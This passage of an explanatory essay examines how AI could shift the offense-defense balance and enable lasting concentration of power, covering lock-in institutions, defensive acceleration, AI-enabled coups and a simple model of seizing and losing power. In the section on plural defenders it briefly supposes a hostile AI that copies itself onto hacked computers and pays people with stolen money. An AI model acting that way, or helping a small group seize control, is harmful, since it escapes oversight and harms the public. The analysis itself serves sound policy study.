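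Better models and cheaper computing don't clearly favor citizens over the government, even if both have them. Encryption can help citizens more because the government's AI can't read encrypted data, but it doesn't stop street cameras from recording people's faces.

### When strikes and protests no longer hurt

Private communication helps people act together, but a government that doesn't need those people can ignore them. Suppose a million workers go on strike and each costs the country $200 a day in lost output, or $200 million in total. A government that could end the strike with concessions worth $50 million a day has good reason to give in. If AI can do 95% of the strikers' work, the loss falls to $10 million a day and the government can wait. It would then take five million strikers for the loss to match the cost of the concessions. Encryption might help organizers recruit more strikers,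 but it wouldn't increase the loss each one causes.

Automation would also make people less willing to join a strike. In Granovetter's account, a person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. If automation leaves a strike little chance of success, the expected benefits shrink and thresholds rise.

Stead and Hobbs call the general problem "human redundancy". People have kept a say in how they are governed partly because rulers needed their labor, spending, military service and cooperation. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that even a selfish government has a reason to look after its people, because healthy, contented people are more productive and pay more tax. That reason would largely disappear if AI companies paid nearly all the taxes.

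Rulers also need people to carry out repression, and police officers and soldiers can refuse. Beraja and colleagues found a small sign that this dependence is weakening in China. Police departments that bought facial-recognition AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. The software had probably replaced some patrols, but officers still made the arrests.

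Partial automation could give some workers more power for a while. If a few thousand technicians kept the data centers and power stations running, their strike might do more damage than one by a million office workers. But a government could watch a few thousand people closely, or pay them well enough to stay loyal. Voters would still have some power, whether or not their work mattered, as long as they could remove the government in elections.

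### How much surveillance a state needs

States have good reasons for some surveillance. Terrorists and people planning a coup can use the same encrypted apps as peaceful protesters. The case for surveillance is stronger if AI lets a few people do far more damage, for example by helping them make a biological weapon. A state that could not investigate such people might fail to protect its citizens, and after a disaster those citizens might accept much harsher surveillance than they would have before.

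The case against mass surveillance is that the state can use the same records and tools against its opponents. A law may restrict their use to terrorism cases, but a later government can change the law and keep the equipment. The danger depends partly on how likely a country is to end up with a government that would do this, and people who trust their institutions tend to worry less.

Both sides could accept some targeted surveillance. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, says searches of private messages should require concrete suspicion of a crime, a judge's order and an individually named suspect. They disagree about how to handle crimes no one suspects yet, which only a broader search might uncover.

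Like the law, the cost of each search can protect citizens' privacy. Suppose breaking into a phone costs the police $1,000. Searching 100 suspects' phones would cost $100,000, which a state can easily afford, but searching all 50 million phones in a country would cost $50 billion. A scanner already installed on every phone removes this protection, because searching everyone costs hardly more than searching 100 people. If AI cut the cost of hacking to $1 per phone, a government could also search the whole country for $50 million, unless phone makers used AI to fix the security flaws first.

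## How strong defenses can keep rulers in power

A ruler who can stop every strike and uprising at home may still lose power to a foreign army. Hitler's regime ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge after less than four years of their rule. If AI made defense so easy that no state could conquer another, there would be fewer wars, but governments like these would be safe from one of the few things that could remove them.

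### When conquest stops

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the causes of the upheavals that have kept overturning what people build. Rulers die and their successors want different things, new inventions weaken old elites, leaders make mistakes, their subjects rebel, and foreigners invade. MacAskill is responding to the many people who think that, because of such upheavals, nothing done today will still matter in a million years unless it causes human extinction.

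Foreign interference could end if one power came to dominate all the others, or if defense became so strong that even a weak state could hold its territory against a strong one. In the second case, conquest would no longer replace one kind of government with another, and whoever held land and resources at the start could keep them. They might sell some or give some away, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who started with what.

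MacAskill expects fast AI progress to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. He does not predict a permanent balance of power, and he leaves open whether one would be good.

### Many states, each with a secure ruler

Strong defenses let many states survive side by side. They also make each ruler safe from outsiders, which may be a much worse result.

Strong defenses can stop any one state from ruling the world while protecting rulers who dominate their own states. In a hypothetical world of ten states with equal wealth and population, an attacker must spend ten dollars to overcome each dollar of defense. Even nine states together could not conquer the tenth, because they would have only nine dollars for each of its dollars. But if a ruler and 100 associates in each of seven states command an automated army and can read everyone's messages, about 700 people hold largely unchecked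 power over 70% of humanity. The three free states could not overthrow any of these rulers by force.

North Korea is already a partial example of strong defenses keeping rulers in power. South Korea is far richer and has the United States as an ally, but North Korea's nuclear weapons and artillery make an invasion too dangerous, and one family has ruled the country since 1948.

This distinction explains why MacAskill writes of lasting defense dominance "enabling a permanently stable concentration of power" in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper. Strong defenses would stop anyone from conquering the world, but power could still be concentrated inside each state. The starting distribution could also be very unequal. A country that held 60% of the world's resources when conquest became impossible could keep them.

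Easy conquest could be worse, because if a tyranny among the ten states conquered the other nine, no free society would remain. Strong defenses make it more likely that some tyrannies survive, but they also make this outcome less likely.

### Institutions that do not need loyal people

Invasion is only one of the dangers a regime faces. Suppose that each year a regime has a 1% chance of losing a war of conquest and a 2% chance of falling to its own army, officials or people. It would last about 33 years on average, or about 50 without the risk of conquest. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and no one had invaded it.

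AI might remove the internal dangers too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI able to do any human job would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of aims for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

The institution would first have to preserve its founders' aims. A written constitution leaves gaps, but an AI trained to understand the founders' intentions could apply them to cases they never considered. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means. The institution could store copies of the AI in many places and repair damaged data by using the version that most copies share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five 0.001%.

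Making the AI act on those aims forever would be harder, because it would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the AI often, testing it in simulated crises and having fresh copies of the original judge difficult cases. A vote among copies would cancel out random changes, but it would not help if the same new argument persuaded every copy. A very cautious institution could keep its AI away from such arguments, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

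A country that halted its progress would normally risk conquest by neighbors that kept inventing. Strong defenses could remove that risk, so they might make it safe for a regime to stagnate.

The institution would also have to survive its enemies. If AI replaced soldiers, police and officials, there would be none left to desert or join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues' argument that an institution could survive its enemies assumes that it already dominates the world. But they add that if nobody could threaten occupied territory, an institution could keep its territory even if it met an equally powerful alien civilization. By the same reasoning, a single country might not need to dominate its rivals to keep its own territory.

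They are fairly confident about preserving aims and resisting enemies, but less sure that an AI's aims would stay fixed. They also assume that developers can make AI pursue the intended aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one.

### Rulers who do not die

MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s. Stalin could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy might pursue its own happiness, so the copies could end up in conflict. An AI designed to serve one aim might be more reliable than copies of a person.

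The evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. They also cite Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they die of old age, but death may be the main limit for those secure enough to stay until then, as Stalin and Mao did.

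MacAskill thinks rulers might eventually not need to watch their subjects. If they could choose the preferences of the AI systems and children who made up the next generation, they could design a population that approved of them.

### Extending power a little at a time

A ruler does not need all of this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

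Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table assumes that each period is twice as long as the one before, and that the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in the first:

| Periods completed | Total years in power | Chance of lasting, if the risk stays at 10% per period | Chance of lasting, if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
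| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk of losing power halves each period, a ruler who survives the first few periods will probably never lose it. Even if the risk per period stays constant, the ruler has a 12% chance of lasting ten million years, because the periods grow so long. Both cases require the risk per year to keep falling, and no past regime has managed that for long.

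Strong defenses would help most early on, while a regime still depends on people and has little protection against its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group could begin without knowing exactly what it wanted to preserve, and decide later. The process could also preserve good institutions. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might end up shaping the distant future if the United States leads in AI and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

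### Whether star systems would be easy to hold

MacAskill thinks space settlement could plausibly make defense dominance permanent. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that claim them first could keep them indefinitely. A first-come rule would favor whoever was strongest at the time, while an auction would favor the richest. The claims might come soon after AI speeds up industry, because he estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

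Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers a war between two equally advanced civilizations in neighboring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart. He concludes that an attacker would have to spend far more than a prepared defender. Wiblin, who explains the argument in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, describes three weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim using information that will be five million years old when the beam arrives. They could hit planets but not billions of small habitats that keep changing course.
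- **Projectiles** can steer toward a target. At 90% of the speed of light, one would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and a small push could make it miss.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down. As a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, they must carry their own fuel for braking. If a ship needs nine tons of fuel for each ton that arrives, the attacker has to launch ten.

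An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts Millidge's conclusion but finds errors in the physics. For example, magnetic sails might slow ships without fuel, which would help attackers. Lasers would also spread out much more than Millidge assumed, which would help defenders. The critique also objects that Millidge assumes two equal sides, when one would usually be stronger.

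Millidge's argument also depends on enormous distances, and stars are much closer together than galaxies. The same projectile fired from the nearest star would arrive with less than six months' warning. Within one solar system, defense may be weaker still. An earlier post on Millidge's site, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), calls planets a "deathtrap" because they are easy to find and an attacker could steer an asteroid into one. Experts disagree even about whether attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that new technology favors attackers, while Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* calls offense dominance in orbit a misperception.

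One actor might also take most of the solar system's energy before anyone settles other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar panels orbiting the sun. It estimates that a rival who started four years late would need to invest 80 times as much to catch up ($40 billion rather than $500 million). A commenter replied that rivals with the same technology would not wait that long. But if one actor did win the race, strong defenses between the stars would protect an already extremely unequal distribution of energy.

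### What could still force change

Past defensive advantages have not lasted. MacAskill acknowledges that attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. If each decade brought a 5% chance of an invention that made conquest possible again, a defensive advantage would have a 50% chance of ending within about 135 years and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Foreign countries can also change a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that communist officials in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Citizens can leave, and a regime that wants foreign goods has to offer something in return. These pressures would be weaker on a regime whose AI did most of the country's work, because the regime could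 do without both its citizens and its trade.

Another objection, from a reader of MacAskill's summary, is that if several lasting institutions with different values competed, natural selection among them might keep changing the world. That could happen while some resources were unclaimed, because the faster-growing institutions would take more of them. Once every resource had an owner who could defend it, a stagnant regime could keep its share however fast its rivals improved.

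An end to such competition could be good for free societies. A small democracy next to an empire would not have to become a garrison state to survive. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists a defensive advantage among the things that could let people choose their future rather than have competition force it on them. Finnveden and colleagues also note that an institution could be stable against everything except a vote by citizens.

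But free societies can become tyrannies without being invaded. If each had a 1% chance every year of falling to a ruler whom neither its citizens nor foreign armies could remove, about half would be tyrannies after 69 years, and they would stay that way. Strong defenses against foreign attack therefore protect freedom for long only in countries that can also prevent or reverse coups.

### What would make the advantage permanent

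MacAskill's argument requires defense to be dominant both until and at technological maturity, the point at which people have made every major invention. Before then, a new invention could make conquest easy again, and even a brief period of easy conquest could be enough for one state to eliminate the others. Defense would also have to be dominant against every kind of attack that could bring down a government. A country with perfect defenses against missiles might still be vulnerable to hacking or an engineered disease.

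No regime could be sure that it had reached technological maturity. If it stopped its own research, it would risk a rival eventually finding a way through its defenses.

Rulers could reduce that risk by agreeing to stop looking for new weapons. MacAskill thinks AI could enforce treaties indefinitely if each side could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey them. Such a treaty could prevent a catastrophic arms race. A group of dictators could also use one to protect their borders from new weapons and to promise never to help one another's dissidents.

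## Building defensive technology first, or centralizing control

A treaty between governments cannot stop a private person who has learned to make a weapon of mass destruction at home. If AI makes such weapons cheap, a few governments could respond by watching everybody and keeping the most dangerous technology to themselves. Alternatively, people could build protections first and spread them widely, so that fewer attacks succeed and no central authority has to prevent every attack.

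### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments might have confiscated glass and raided homes, but explosions would still have destroyed many cities.

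The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
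- People and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

Changing people's motives would not help much. If one person in a million would use a weapon that destroys a city, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom thinks halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, partly because some weapons would need only one user. He therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance.

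His most extreme example of policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and an officer can send police or a drone if something looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output in total. Global governance would stop states from using such weapons and force every state to monitor its own citizens. A country that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy would be treated much like a failed state that shelters terrorists.

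Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of concentrating power. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that one dominant superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone else would, in theory, be enough to stabilize the world. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such control would outweigh its dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

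Governments may not be able to wait for proof of a black ball before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. Bostrom suggests that they could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. But a group planning a coup could then seize a complete system for watching everyone.

### The case for a monopoly on dangerous AI

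*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an online forum, applies similar reasoning to AI. It assumes that advanced AI will make it possible to build cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, and that training such AI will keep getting cheaper. The number of people able to destroy civilization would then keep growing. Deterrence may work between two superpowers, but it becomes less reliable as more people get the weapons. If each owner had a 0.1% chance of using one in a given year, the chance of somebody doing so would be 0.2% with two owners and 63% with 1,000.

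The essay predicts that the United States and China will take over the first laboratories that build superintelligent AI. The two countries could then use their lead to prevent anyone else from building it. Other people could still use restricted versions, such as a medical AI that invents drugs but refuses to design diseases.

Everyone else would depend on the goodwill of the few people who controlled the unrestricted AI. The essay argues that this might be tolerable because AI could make goods so cheap that one generous ruler could support everyone with a small part of his wealth. His weapons would deter less generous rulers from stopping him.

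A commenter took the opposite view, that cheap offensive weapons are desirable. The commenter argued that many powerful people want to dominate others more than they want to help them, and that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. In the commenter's view, a world in which only the largest powers had offensive weapons would resemble North Korea. The comparison with firearms works best for weapons that people can aim. A peasant could shoot a knight without killing his own neighbors, but an engineered disease would kill mostly ordinary people, so it would be a poor way for them to defend their rights.

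### What defensive acceleration means

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid such monopolies. For *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he asked people on three online platforms what to do with a technology too dangerous for everyone to use. They overwhelmingly preferred delaying it for ten years to giving a monopoly to any of the three possible monopolists he named. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result matched his own distrust of plans that give a small group extreme power and rely on it to behave well.

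His alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc: speeding up technologies that protect people, ahead of those that help attackers or central controllers. It builds on a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002, which was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin adds that the protection should not depend on good people being in charge. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains his criteria by describing what goes wrong without each of them:

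| What people leave out | What Buterin expects to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Favoring defense | A catastrophe, or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power |
| Decentralization and democracy | The central authority itself becomes a source of danger |
| Acceleration | People lose the benefits of technology, and those who secretly keep developing it get ahead |

Buterin also argues that easy defense helps democracy. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he attributes its survival partly to its mountains. But mountains could protect a dictator just as well, and castles protected feudal lords, so he also requires defenses to spread power.

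### Four kinds of protection

One example in biology is cleaner indoor air. Filters remove germs from the air, and far-UVC lamps kill them with ultraviolet light. If each patient would otherwise infect three other people, halving transmission with filters and lamps reduces that to 1.5. Buterin imagines a future outbreak in which 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket detector finds the virus, and stay home if they test positive. If this stops two-thirds of the infections those people would have caused, the average falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak that started with 100 cases would then have about 35 in its tenth round of infections, compared with almost six million without any of these measures.

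In computer security, sandboxing limits what a program can reach. A web browser runs each site's code in a closed area, so a malicious site cannot normally read files on the computer. An attacker who exploits one flaw to take control inside that area needs a second flaw to escape it.

Physical resilience includes solar panels and batteries that power a home when the grid fails. Buterin considers such protection underrated because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than explosions and radiation.

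For shared information, Buterin praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one. He treats information separately from computer security because people often disagree about who the attacker is in disputes over information.

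### What people had built by late 2026

The best evidence that defensive technology works comes from computer security and air defense. In DARPA's contest, AI systems patched 61% of the planted flaws, and by late November 2026 Ukraine was stopping about nine in ten of Russia's slower drones. Governments and companies paid for these defenses because they faced immediate threats, and neither success depended on Buterin's movement. Those governments and companies still control many of the defenses.

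Programs closer to Buterin's ideas have received money, but there is less evidence of their effects. According to *My techno-optimism*, an organization called Balvi has funded air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere, along with research on far-UVC lamps and vaccines. Balvi began with money from an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, and it requires the projects it funds to be open source, so anyone can copy them. In 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and on government identity systems that let people prove facts about themselves without revealing everything else. This is an advocate's account of what people built, and it includes no figures for infections or attacks prevented.

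Newer efforts are further from showing results. Britain launched a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind Join UK's New AI Biosecurity Mission*). The lab is meant to improve disease detection and medical research, but it is too new to have affected an epidemic. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, started a defensive acceleration program after Buterin's first essay, but the number of companies it produces will not measure whether they made anyone safer.

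The switch to post-quantum encryption is under way but unfinished. Cryptography has long been a standard example of a field that favors defenders, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 show that a defensive advantage can disappear in parts of a field.

### When defensive tools help attackers

Many defensive tools are dual-use, meaning they can also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws is useful to hackers, and a missile shield makes it safer for its owner to strike first. A government could secretly vaccinate its own people against a disease before releasing it.

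Buterin accepts that no classification will be perfect, but he thinks the principle holds despite unclear cases. Making a vaccine's recipe public can also reduce the danger, because other countries can then make it too and an attacker loses most of the advantage. An air filter is safer still, because it is hard to hurt anyone with one. Buterin thinks tools for living without long supply chains are unlikely to help attackers, but a country that could feed and power itself through a nuclear war would have less to fear from starting one.

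Attackers may also adopt new technology before defenders do, even if defenders get access to it first. Passive protections avoid some of this delay because they do not require people to recognize an attack. For example, air filters already installed in a school work against a new disease from the first day.

Buterin would also use the law to speed up adoption. If an AI hacked a company's machines and used them to cause a disaster, the company would be liable. This would give every owner a reason to improve security. But a small water company that cannot install ordinary patches might also be unable to pay the damages, so it would need help in addition to the threat of liability.

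### If some weapons have no defense

Defensive acceleration is weakest if even one cheap weapon has no adequate defense. If a society faces five kinds of weapon and has an independent 90% chance of developing a good defense against each, it has only a 59% chance of covering them all. The forum essay gives mirror life as a possible example of a weapon without an adequate defense. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror-image molecules, and outbreak monitoring and antibiotics might fail against them. The essay also argues that the cost of defense grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while the cost of attack grows only linearly.

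The claim about costs is too general. It is most plausible when each threat needs its own defense, as two diseases may need two vaccines. But the same air filter can protect people from both diseases, and the same backup generator can keep a hospital running after a cyberattack or a storm. Still, a filter would not stop an organism that spread through soil or food.

A dangerous technology with no good defense may have to be restricted, but that does not require watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to the public. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of people who do dangerous work. Such rules give some officials and companies more power, but much less than making everyone wear a camera would. Bostrom points out that the rules would fail if the weapon needed only materials that everyone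 already had. In that case, defensive acceleration could not fully replace the universal surveillance he describes, except perhaps by finding the danger early enough to delay the weapon's development.

### Who pays

Protection is often a public good, which helps people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose an air filter costs a café $1,000 a year and saves it $300 in sick leave. The filter also saves $3,000 for customers and the people they would have infected. The café has no financial reason to buy it, although society would gain $2,300 overall.

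Governments can pay for such things through taxes, but Buterin worries that central planners would abuse their control or fund the wrong projects. He has supported quadratic funding, in which a shared pool adds to people's donations. In the standard formula, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If one person gives $100, the project receives $100, but if 100 people give $1 each, it receives $10,000. The method rewards broad support, but someone with 100 fake accounts could exploit it. Buterin also reports that it tends to become a popularity contest, in which little-known software that many other programs depend on may get nothing.

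In deep funding, his newer method, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. He thinks people answer such narrow questions better than broad ones. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. AI models compete to answer the comparisons the jurors don't have time to make, and the mechanism favors the models that agree best with the jurors. Deep funding could reduce the influence of insiders, but somebody still has to fill the shared pool, and for a national supply of vaccines that will probably be a government.

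### If defense comes too late

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who expect superintelligent AI within about six years. They argued that vaccines, secure software and new funding methods might take decades, and that one AI project could pull far ahead before those were ready.

He first proposes legal liability for AI users and for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He admits that this would not restrain militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would run only with weekly signatures from all three of a group of international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's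 computers and leave another's running.

This is also a limited form of central control. Anyone who captured one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI worldwide, but could not use the lock to give an ally exclusive access. A government with a secret stock of unlocked chips would gain an enormous advantage during a pause, so inspectors would have to find such stocks beforehand. Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

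The debate sharpened in November 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander defended a fallback he calls Plan C. As Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the AI companies most concerned with safety would race as far ahead as possible, then pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous. They would work on making it safe and release it at the last moment before others caught up. Buterin objects that almost anyone can believe they are the good side, so a plan to dominate everyone else is a bad rule for everyone to follow.

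Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, rather than Plan C, according to his reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people building something that might kill everyone should normally stop, but agrees that Alexander still supports a global pause.

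A lead does have defensive value. Discussing weaknesses in cryptography, Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* (2026) that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. But a company with enough time to repair the world's defenses would also have enough time to attack them. If rivals catch up within three weeks, as OpenAI did with Mythos, the leader has little time to do either. Plan C therefore works only if the company has a long lead and nobody inside it or its government misuses that lead.

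### Who controls the defenses

A defense can make people safer and still give power to whoever runs it. *My techno-optimism* gives the example of email. The fight against spam made it very hard to start a new provider, so a few large companies came to run most people's email. Starlink kept Ukraine connected when Russia invaded, but one company operates the network and could restrict access to it.

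The defenses described so far differ in how much power they give their operators:

| Defense | Who can switch it off or misuse it |
|---|---|
| Air filters and home batteries | Each owner, for one building |
| Open-source vaccine | Nobody can withdraw the recipe, though a government could control the factories |
| Community Notes | The company that owns the network |
| Monitored DNA synthesis | A few companies and their regulators |
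| National missile shield | One government |
| High-tech Panopticon | Whoever controls the monitoring centers |

A government can pay for a defense without controlling it. It could fund a vaccine and publish the recipe, or buy every household a battery that works without an internet connection. Britain's new laboratory could help many countries if it shared its results, or strengthen the state and three large AI companies if they kept the results to themselves. Some results may be too dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a disease harder to detect. Several governments could share control of those results, so that no single government decided who received protection.

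EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin also wants wider access to open-weight models and to split the weights of some models. Splitting a model's weights would presumably require several holders to cooperate to run it, which would suit a model too dangerous to publish. Open weights would suit defensive tools that many people need.

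### AI defenders in a world with many AI powers

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI and that protecting critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. If many governments and companies had advanced AI, each could use it to watch for hostile AI, protect networks and laboratories, and help people respond to an attack. Their defenses could overlap. If an attack had to pass three independent layers and each missed 20% of attacks, only 0.8% would succeed. If all three used the same model, an attack that got past one might get past the others, and up to 20% could succeed.

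A defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked computers and pay people with stolen money. The defender might need permission from a hacked computer's owner or a court before pursuing the hostile AI onto that computer. But the defender could openly use far more money and equipment, and could ask the police and the public for help.

A government could let its defending AI enter any computer and shut down any system it judged to be hostile. That would remove most of the defender's legal handicap, but it would give the government a way to disable its opponents' AI. Several defenders under different governments would make such abuse harder. But governments would be reluctant to let a foreign AI into their networks, so a hostile AI could hide in whichever country was slowest to act.

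## How assumptions about the balance change estimates of concentrated power

How much defensive technology is worth depends partly on how likely concentrated power is without it. A forecaster can estimate this in three steps:

chance of lasting control = chance that someone gains a large lead × chance that the lead brings control × chance that control lasts

If there is a 40% chance of a large lead, a 20% chance that its holder can turn it into control, and a 50% chance that control lasts, the chance of all three is 4%. The second and third figures assume that the earlier steps have happened.

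The offense-defense balance affects the second step most directly, because a smaller lead is enough when attack is easy. At the third step the ruler becomes the defender, so easy attack helps the ruler's opponents, if they still have the means to attack, while strong defenses help the ruler. The first step depends mainly on research, chips and money, but a follower can also shorten the lead by hacking the leader and stealing its model.

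Some routes to power do not require a lead in AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains that a head of state could put software loyal to him on the army's robots even if his opponents had equally good AI, because they could not install theirs on machines the government controls. An estimate for that route would start with the probability that one person decides whom the state's AI obeys.

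### A model of seizing and losing power

The three-step formula leaves out time. A simple model adds it by supposing that power is always either dispersed or concentrated. While power is dispersed, there is a chance s each year that someone seizes it. While it is concentrated, there is a chance r each year that it disperses again. If p is the chance that power is concentrated, then

dp/dt = s(1 − p) − rp

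Starting from dispersed power, the chance of concentration after t years is

p(t) = s/(s + r) × (1 − e^(−(s + r)t))

The values of s and r below are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Assumption | s | r | After 30 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is easy, and rulers fall as easily as they rise | 5% | 5% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Defense is strong, and protects rulers most | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% | 38% | 91% |
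| Defense is strong, but does not protect anyone who seizes power | 0.5% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Attack is easy until one winner disarms everyone else | 5% | 0.05% | 77% | 98% | 99% |

In the first row, someone seizes power after 20 years on average and holds it for another 20. In the second, someone seizes power after 200 years on average and holds it for another 2,000. Strong defenses lower the chance that power is concentrated after 30 years from 48% to 14%, but raise the long-run chance from 50% to 91%. The chance is higher in the second row than in the first after about 145 years. Two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether strong defenses are good if one cares mostly about the next few decades and the other about the next thousand years.

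The long-run result depends only on the ratio of s to r. If strong defenses made both ten times smaller, power would still be concentrated half the time but would change hands less often. The third row gives the result if strong defenses protected elections, courts and armies from a takeover but did not protect a ruler who got past them. The last row shows that easy attack does not always lead to frequent changes of ruler, because once a conqueror has disarmed everyone else, nobody is left to use cheap weapons.

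The model's main weakness is that it keeps s and r constant. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says he expects the danger of AI-enabled coups to pass. If governments and armies came to run on AI that upheld a balance of power, he thinks it could become impossible to end democracy unless most people wanted to. If s stayed at 0.5% for 30 years and then fell to zero, with r as in the second row, the chance of concentration would peak at 14% and slowly decline instead of climbing to 91%. But r could also fall over time if a ruler used their power to make losing it less likely.

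### What each assumption changes

Each row of the next table lists an assumption about one domain and shows whether it would raise or lower the chance of each of three outcomes. The section on that domain gives the evidence for and against the assumption.

| Assumption | Dominance by one state | Seizure by a small group | Entrenched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber:** attackers keep the advantage | Raises it, although followers can also steal the leader's AI | Raises it, especially if the army is automated | Lowers it if opponents can hack the regime, raises it if only the regime can hack |
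| **Adoption speed:** attackers use new AI first | Raises it for a while, most of all if the lead is secret | Raises it, because plotters need few approvals | Little effect once defenders catch up |
| **Battlefield:** taking ground stays hard | Lowers it | Little effect while armies need soldiers | Raises it, because foreign armies cannot remove the ruler |
| **Production:** numbers matter more than design | Moves the advantage from the AI leader to the largest manufacturer | Lowers it, because a secret army takes longer to build | Little direct effect |
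| **Nuclear:** enough weapons survive a first strike | Lowers it greatly if rivals have such weapons | Little effect | Raises it in nuclear-armed states |
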